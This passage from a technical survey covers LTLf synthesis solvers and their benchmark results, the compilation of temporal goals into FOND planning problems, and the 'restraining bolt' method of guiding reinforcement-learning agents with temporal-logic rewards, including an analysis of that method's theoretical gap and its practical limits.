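- `gr1`, which adds GR(1) conditions. These have the form "if certain things happen infinitely often, then certain others do too", and this mode needs a separate solver called Slugs.

The agent can win the game for the strong version of G(a → X b) under the fairness assumption that a is false infinitely often. It sets b to true at every step and stops at the first step where a is false. By then every earlier request has been answered and no new one is open. In the ordinary game, the environment can win only by keeping a true forever, which the assumption forbids.

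The software is at an early stage. In November 2024, Favorito and Zhu published version 0.1.0-alpha.1, which accompanied a 2025 conference paper.

### Building the DFA during the search

LydiaSyft cannot start solving the game until Lydia has built the whole DFA, even if the agent could win within a few states of the start. Forward solvers build the DFA top-down, using formulas as states, and stop as soon as they know whether the agent can win from the initial state. This can avoid most of the construction, but a solver without the complete DFA can't minimise it. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach dominates.

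The main difficulty of the forward approach is the number of possible moves from each state. In 2022, De Giacomo, Favorito and others presented Cynthia, which compiles each formula into a sentential decision diagram, a relative of the BDD in which one branch can cover many assignments. Favorito found that these compilations could require too much computation, and wrote Nike to avoid them.

Nike adapts the DPLL algorithm, a classic method for deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. It picks one of the agent's propositions, gives it a value, simplifies the formula and repeats, then does the same for the environment's propositions. The search can follow the first complete move before Nike has computed any others. On F(a ∨ b), setting b to true removes a from the formula and wins at once. If Nike tries false first, the environment can reply with a false, and the search is back at F(a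 ∨ b). Nike treats this loop as a provisional failure and goes on to b true. (In practice the one-step check, which Nike also has, would come first.)

To detect such loops, a solver must recognise when two formulas represent the same state. Nike's fast method compares only their written structure, so it can miss equivalent formulas. For (G a) U (F b), where the agent controls a and the environment controls b, repeated steps can generate longer and longer formulas that all mean the same thing, so the search would never end. Once a formula exceeds three times the size of the original, Nike restarts with a comparison based on BDDs.

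In Favorito's tests on 1,494 formulas, with 300 seconds and 16 GB of memory, Nike did best on the double counters and Cynthia on Nim. Favorito's explanation for the Nim result is that the formulas were easy enough to compile, while Nike spent most of its time generating successors it had already visited.

### The 2025 comparison

Spot's ltlfsynt also builds the DFA during the search, using the direct translation described in the previous section. Duret-Lutz and colleagues turn the decision diagrams into the game. Each test of a proposition is a position that belongs to the player who controls that proposition. The players therefore set one proposition at a time, and identical partial moves share a position. As the program adds positions, it passes wins and losses back to earlier ones.

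They compared ltlfsynt with seven other tools on 1,397 specifications from the Synthesis Competition, an annual contest between solvers. Each run had 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory on a Core i7 processor slowed to 1.6 GHz. The specifications fall into three families. In the games, the agent has to make a binary counter overflow, catch up with a counter that the environment controls, or win at Nim. The patterns are regular formulas such as nested "untils", and the random family consists of random conjunctions of smaller specifications. The table shows how many specifications each tool solved.

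| Tool | Games (120) | Patterns (40) | Random (1,237) | All (1,397) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ltlfsynt, best configuration | 99 | 40 | 1,235 | 1,374 |
| ltlfsynt without preprocessing | 97 | 40 | 1,150 | 1,287 |
| Nike | 20 | 40 | 1,176 | 1,236 |
| Lisa | 34 | 37 | 1,137 | 1,208 |
| MoGuSer | 19 | 40 | 1,086 | 1,145 |
| Lydia | 35 | 38 | 1,069 | 1,142 |
| LydiaSyft | 36 | 40 | 1,063 | 1,139 |
| SyftMax | 36 | 37 | 1,049 | 1,122 |
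| Cynthia | 40 | 40 | 431 | 511 |

MoGuSer is another forward solver, and SyftMax is a later version of Syft. Random formulas make up almost 90% of the set, so they largely determine the totals. Nike solved 94 more specifications than Lydia overall, but Lydia solved 35 games and Nike solved 20. Cynthia solved the fewest specifications overall but more games than any tool except ltlfsynt.

Preprocessing accounts for 87 of the specifications that ltlfsynt solved, and 85 of those are random formulas. The conjuncts of a random formula often have no propositions in common, so ltlfsynt can split the formula into parts with separate outputs and solve each part separately. The other tools do not have this step. With preprocessing switched off, ltlfsynt solved fewer random formulas than Nike but still led overall because of its results on the games.

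The tools perform very differently on some games. On the single counter of size 11, Lydia needed 588 seconds, LydiaSyft 247 and ltlfsynt 1.2. On the Nim game "5 1", Lisa took 153 seconds, Cynthia 455 and ltlfsynt less than 0.1, and the remaining tools failed. With double counters, LydiaSyft reached size 6 and ltlfsynt reached size 20. Much of that gap comes from one-step checks, without which ltlfsynt stopped at size 9. LydiaSyft applies these checks only to the original formula, while ltlfsynt repeats them for every formula it reaches. Nike also repeats them but reached only size 4, so the checks are not the only cause.

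Building the DFA during the search accounts for only a small part of ltlfsynt's results. A configuration that built the whole DFA first, with the same preprocessing, solved 1,360 specifications, including 85 games. Merging construction and search raised the total to 1,364, and one-step checks raised it to 1,374. Most of the advantage over Lydia on the games must therefore come from the faster translation. The merged search does make a large difference on particular formulas, such as the double counter of size 8, where it cut the time from 241 seconds to 33.

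LydiaSyft failed mostly because it ran out of memory. Of its 258 failures, 207 were runs that exceeded 4 GB and only 32 were timeouts, so more memory might narrow the gap. Duret-Lutz and colleagues suspect that MONA's cache of intermediate results, which grows as needed, contributed to such memory failures.

The developers of ltlfsynt ran this comparison, but they have ties to the competing tools. Zhu, who co-wrote LydiaSyft, and De Giacomo are both co-authors of the paper. All the tools gave the same answers about which specifications were realizable. The comparison did not cover the strategies themselves, and the Spot project still describes ltlfsynt's generation of controllers as "highly experimental".

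### Competition results and newer tools

Nike won the LTLf realizability track of the Synthesis Competition in 2023, according to Favorito. Duret-Lutz and colleagues report that Nike, Lisa and LydiaSyft were the top three LTLf tools in both 2023 and 2024. Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* that ltlfsynt took first place in 2025. That ranking supports the developers' own comparison.

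Li and colleagues try to combine minimisation with forward search in a prototype called Cosy. It splits a specification at its outermost "and" and solves a separate game for each part. If the agent cannot win one of these games, it cannot satisfy the whole specification, and Cosy stops. Even if the agent can win every game, the parts may conflict. For example, G b and F ¬b are each realizable, but no trace satisfies both. Cosy therefore keeps the winning states of each game, merges the losing ones into a single state, minimises the result and combines it with those of the other games. A variant, which uses the winning states of one part to guide the search in the next, solved slightly more specifications. Both versions solved some specifications that the other solvers in the test could not.

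Schmitt et al. (2026) take a different approach for LTL on infinite traces. A large reasoning model proposes a hardware circuit, a verification tool checks it against the specification, and the model uses any counterexample to try again. The tool proves that every circuit it accepts meets the specification.

Alon and colleagues extended ltlfsynt to problems in which the controller cannot see all the inputs. Their program, ltlfsynt-po, tracks what must hold for every possible value of the hidden inputs, and it was far faster than the earlier tools for this problem. Spot's documentation has an example with inputs i and u and an output o. If u is true at the last step, i and o must have been equal at some step; if u is false, at least one of them must have been true at some step. A controller that sees both inputs can always finish in one step. If u is hidden, the controller can still finish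 in one step when i is true, because setting o to true satisfies both conditions. When i is false, it may need two steps, one with o false to match i and one with o true.

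## Using the automata in planning and reinforcement learning

In LTLf synthesis, the environment can set its propositions to any values at every step, whereas an automated planner works from a description of the world that lists the available actions and their possible results. Fuggitti's FOND4LTLf uses LTLf2DFA to add a temporal goal to such a description, so that a planner built for ordinary goals can handle the temporal one. The restraining bolt uses the same kind of automata in reinforcement learning, where the agent has no description of the world and learns from rewards.

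### Compiling a goal into PDDL

In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, the current state is always visible but an action can have several outcomes. Fuggitti uses a standard test problem called Triangle Tireworld, in which a car drives along one-way roads, any drive may cause a flat tyre, and some locations have a spare. The solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. A strong policy reaches the goal whatever outcomes occur. A strong-cyclic policy may repeat itself, and is certain to reach the goal only if every possible outcome of an action occurs sooner or later.

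Planners read such problems in PDDL, which uses two files. The domain file defines predicates and actions with variables, so one "move" action covers every road. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A temporal goal such as F vehicle-at(l13) names a particular object, so its DFA cannot go directly into the domain file. FOND4LTLf replaces the object with a variable. The two DFA states, "waiting" and "satisfied", become the predicates `waiting(?x)` and `satisfied(?x)`, and l13 appears only in the problem file. Fuggitti calls the result a parametric DFA.

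FOND4LTLf keeps the DFA in step with the world through a new fluent, `turnDomain`, and a new action, `trans`. Every ordinary action requires `turnDomain` to be true and makes it false. The `trans` action requires it to be false, moves the DFA one transition forward and makes it true again, so the two kinds of action alternate. With the states renamed for readability, `trans` for this goal is:

```
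(:action trans
  :parameters (?x - location)
  :precondition (not (turnDomain))
  :effect (and
    (when (and (waiting ?x) (not (vehicle-at ?x)))
          (turnDomain))
    (when (or (satisfied ?x) (vehicle-at ?x))
          (and (satisfied ?x) (not (waiting ?x)) (turnDomain)))))
```

The rest of the problem changes as follows:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | F vehicle-at(l13) | `(and (satisfied l13) (turnDomain))` |
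| Initial state | car at l11, roads, spares | the same, with `(waiting l13)` and `(turnDomain)` |
| Ordinary actions | move, change tyre | the same, with the `turnDomain` condition and effect |

The new goal describes only the final state, so any FOND planner that supports the PDDL features involved can solve the problem. Fuggitti used FOND-SAT, which converts planning into a Boolean satisfiability problem. For the similar goal F vehicle-at(l31), FOND-SAT found a strong policy in 0.29 seconds. The policy is to drive from l11 to l21, change the tyre there if it is flat, and drive on to l31. FOND4LTLf then deletes the `trans` steps from the policy.

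Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, prove that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original has one. With the encoding they give, this holds only if the trace begins after the first action. `turnDomain` starts out true, so an ordinary action comes before the first `trans` and the DFA never reads the initial state. For example, if the car starts at l11, the goal F vehicle-at(l11) is already true, but the compiled problem has no solution because no road leads back there. Starting with `turnDomain` false would make the DFA read the initial state.

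### What the compilation costs

Each DFA state adds a fluent to the planning problem. Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for LTLf/LDLf Goals in Practice*, lists this as a main limitation because DFAs can be very large. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, show that the worst-case time for FOND planning is exponential in the size of the domain and doubly exponential in the size of the goal formula.

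The alternation also makes policies longer. In the FOND-SAT example, three of the policy's seven states exist only to run `trans`. Planners also often have incomplete support for conditional effects, the "when" clauses above. FOND4LTLf can avoid them by splitting `trans` into one action per clause, with the clause's condition as a precondition. These preconditions may contain "or", which some planners don't accept either, but WhiteMech's *FOND4LTLf* has a command-line option to remove it. The repository last changed in November 2024.

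Pereira and colleagues used the compilation for goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from its actions. Their program compiles each candidate goal, obtains a policy for it from a planner, and compares the observed actions with the possible runs of that policy. In their example, a car starts at location 11 and may be heading for location 51, 33 or 15. An observer sees it drive to 21 and later change a tyre at 22. The program gives these observations a likelihood of 0.03 for destination 51, 0.82 for 33 and 0.74 for 15. The tyre change nearly rules out 51, because the policy for 51 never visits 22. The policies for 33 and 15 both visit 22, so the correct destination, 33, scores only slightly higher than 15.

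Pereira and colleagues tested the method in six planning domains and report that it recognises temporal goals accurately. The lead author is at the University of Manchester, but Fuggitti and De Giacomo are co-authors, so this work is not an independent use of the software.

### Past goals without a DFA

Goals in PPLTL, the pure-past logic, allow a planner to avoid building the DFA. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, start from the fact that an LTLf formula depends on how the trace might continue, while a past formula already has a truth value on the history so far. To update that value, they use the step-by-step rule behind the smaller DFAs for past formulas, which in symbols is

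φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)).

The compilation adds one fluent for each "yesterday" or "since" in the goal, to store the value from the previous step, and every action updates these fluents.

The driving goal "at 13, and once at 23" needs one new fluent, `seen23`, which starts false. Every action gains the effect "if the car is at 23 or `seen23` is true, make `seen23` true". PDDL evaluates such conditions before the action changes anything, so `seen23` becomes true on the first action after the car reaches 23. The final goal is "at 13, and either at 23 or `seen23`". For the same goal, FOND4LTLf uses three state predicates plus `turnDomain` and the `trans` action. Unlike FOND4LTLf, this encoding also takes the initial state into account.

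The planner generates only the combinations of these values that its search reaches, so in effect it builds the relevant part of the DFA during the search. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the worst-case complexity of FOND planning with past goals is singly exponential in the size of the goal formula.

The advantage depends on having a short past formula. LTLf and PPLTL can express the same properties, but the best known translations between them are triply exponential in the worst case. Many common patterns have short versions in both. For example, G(a → F b), "every a has a b at the same step or later", becomes ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)) in PPLTL. The past version rules out an a that has had no b at the same step or since.

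Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals*, implemented the method in a tool, Plan4Past, and tested it on 333 problems about stacking blocks, delivering coffee and operating planetary rovers. They compared two versions of Plan4Past with ltlfond2fond, an older compiler for LTLf goals. They wrote the past formulas by hand and checked that each had the same minimal DFA as the LTLf original. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. The table shows how many problems each combination of compiler and planner solved.

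| Domain | Plan4Past with PRP | Plan4Past with Paladinus | ltlfond2fond with PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (94) | 86 | 72 | 61 |
| Coffee (70) | 50 | 35 | 32 |
| Rovers (169) | 116 | 52 | 73 |
| All (333) | 252 | 159 | 166 |

All three combinations solved the 43 problems from earlier work, so the differences come from the 290 larger ones that Bonassi and colleagues generated. Plan4Past with the planner PRP solved the most, but ltlfond2fond was faster on 130 problems. ltlfond2fond also solved all 40 rover problems whose goal was to complete at least one of several tasks, while the two Plan4Past combinations solved 37 and 20. The DFA for such a goal has two states however many tasks the goal lists, but Plan4Past works from the formula, so it doesn't benefit from the small DFA.

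Plan4Past needs no additional actions in theory, but PRP had trouble preprocessing the many conditional effects, so Bonassi and colleagues moved them into a separate `check` action that runs before each ordinary one. The version that did best therefore alternates between two kinds of action, much as FOND4LTLf does. The test did not include FOND4LTLf, the group's own earlier tool, so it does not show how much Plan4Past improves on it. *Planning for temporally extended goals in pure-past linear temporal logic* (Gerevini and Scala, 2025) reports that Plan4Past also does better overall than planning approaches for LTLf goals when the comparison includes classical planning, where each action has one outcome.

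### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning agent to which an outside authority attaches a set of temporal rules. The set is called a restraining bolt, after the device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. The agent and the bolt have different sensors. In one example, a robot serves drinks at a party and can perceive locations and objects. The bolt also receives each guest's identity, age and the items they have already had, which it needs for rules such as "no alcohol for minors".

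A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the agent's task with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function Tr that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The agent knows S and A but has to learn Tr and R by trial and error. The bolt has its own set of fluents, which the agent can't see, and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where each φᵢ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over those fluents and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it.

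Each formula φᵢ has a minimal DFA with a set of states Qᵢ. After each action, the bolt reads its fluents, moves every DFA one step forward, and sends the agent the new DFA states and any rewards. The agent then learns on the product

S′ = Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S,

where m is the number of formulas. For a move from s to s′ with action a, the total reward is

R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over all i whose DFA is now in an accepting state.

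The fluents themselves stay hidden from the agent.

Without the DFA states, the bolt's rewards would depend on the history of the run, while standard learning methods assume that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate Q(x, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state x. After receiving reward r and reaching state x′, it updates the estimate:

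Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)).

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. If x includes the DFA states, it contains the information about the past needed to evaluate the formulas, so the learning method does not have to change.

For a robot on a grid of 35 cells with four possible moves, a table with one estimate per cell and move has 35 × 4 = 140 entries. The rule "visit the red cell, and later the blue cell" has a DFA with three states: "red not visited", "red visited" and "done". Its product with the grid has 3 × 35 = 105 states, so the table grows to 420 entries. In a cell between red and blue, the robot should head for red in the first DFA state and for blue in the second, which a policy based on position alone can't do. Adding the rule "never enter a wet cell", which has a two-state DFA, doubles the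 product to 210 states. Ten rules with three-state DFAs would give 3¹⁰ × 35 states, or about two million, although the robot may never reach many of them.

### A gap in the argument

De Giacomo and colleagues state as their main theorem that optimal policies for the product are optimal for the original problem, even though the agent never sees the fluents. The proof drops the current fluents from the calculation because the next DFA state depends only on the current DFA state and the next fluents. But the probability of the next fluents can depend on the current ones.

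Suppose a traffic light alternates between red and green, only the bolt can see it, and the rule is "never cross on red". The DFA stays in the same state until the agent breaks the rule, whatever colour the light is, so the agent can't tell from the product state whether crossing now would break it. The theorem needs the further assumption that the agent's state, the DFA states and the action together determine the probabilities of the next fluents.

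This assumption holds in only some of the paper's examples. It holds in the game Sapientino, where a robot moves over coloured cells, because the robot's position determines the colour. In Breakout, the agent sees the paddle and the ball, but the next bounce also depends on which bricks remain, and only the bolt has that information. Training still worked in Breakout, which suggests that the method can succeed where the theorem does not apply.

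### The experiments

De Giacomo and colleagues trained agents in simulation with n-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from longer runs of actions. An episode ended when the agent satisfied the formula, made it impossible to satisfy, or reached a maximum number of actions. The restraining bolt also gave partial rewards for progress through the DFA to speed up learning.

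| Task | Rule | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks, agent moves and fires | clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks, agent only moves | the same | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, robot moves in any direction | visit two cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, robot drives and turns | visit all three cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | 1 hour |
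| Cocktail party, two guests | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

In all five cases the agent learned a policy that followed the rule. The cocktail robot did so after about one minute. The Breakout runs also show that the same bolt can work for agents with different abilities. But De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training would always find a conforming policy. The results are therefore little guide to how often training would fail under a fixed limit. The paper does not compare the approach with other methods.

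The paper also doesn't name the program that translated its formulas, and it appeared two years before Lydia. Its results therefore support using DFAs in learning, but they aren't evidence for either translator. Either tool could supply the automata for LTLf rules, and Lydia could also supply them for LDLf rules.

### Rewards do not block actions

The bolt can discourage the agent from breaking a rule but can't prevent it. If the robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a drink and the bolt gives 5 for keeping to the rules, the best policy may be to serve wine to a minor. De Giacomo and colleagues note that scaling the bolt's rewards requires knowing the rough size of the agent's own, but they don't cover how to choose the scale. Delay also weakens the bolt's influence. With their discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 5 that arrives 1,000 steps later has a present value of only about 1.8.

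The cocktail party example also shows that conformity can depend on the training conditions. The robot can't perceive age and the guests sit in fixed places, so it can learn only that serving alcohol at a particular seat lowers its reward. If the guests changed seats after training, the robot could serve alcohol to the minor, and the DFA would register the violation only afterwards. Errors in the bolt's sensors are harder to notice. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest using a commercial face-recognition service to determine identity and age. If the service mistook a minor for an adult, the DFA would record no violation and the bolt would reward the robot for breaking the rule.

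De Giacomo and colleagues place their work within research on safety guarantees for learning systems, but they say explicitly that it does not provide such a guarantee. The agent may break the rules during training, and they "do not guarantee the hard satisfaction of constraints even after training". One reason is that the authority can write any rule, including rules the agent cannot follow. This is somewhat at odds with an earlier passage in the same paper, where they expect the learned policy to satisfy the rules in the real world if training is long enough.

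The restraining bolt differs from methods such as shielding, which overrides actions that would break a rule. Verifying a learned policy would require modeling how the agent's actions affect the bolt's fluents and then checking the policy against that model. The bolt doesn't need such a model during learning, so this work would still have to be done.
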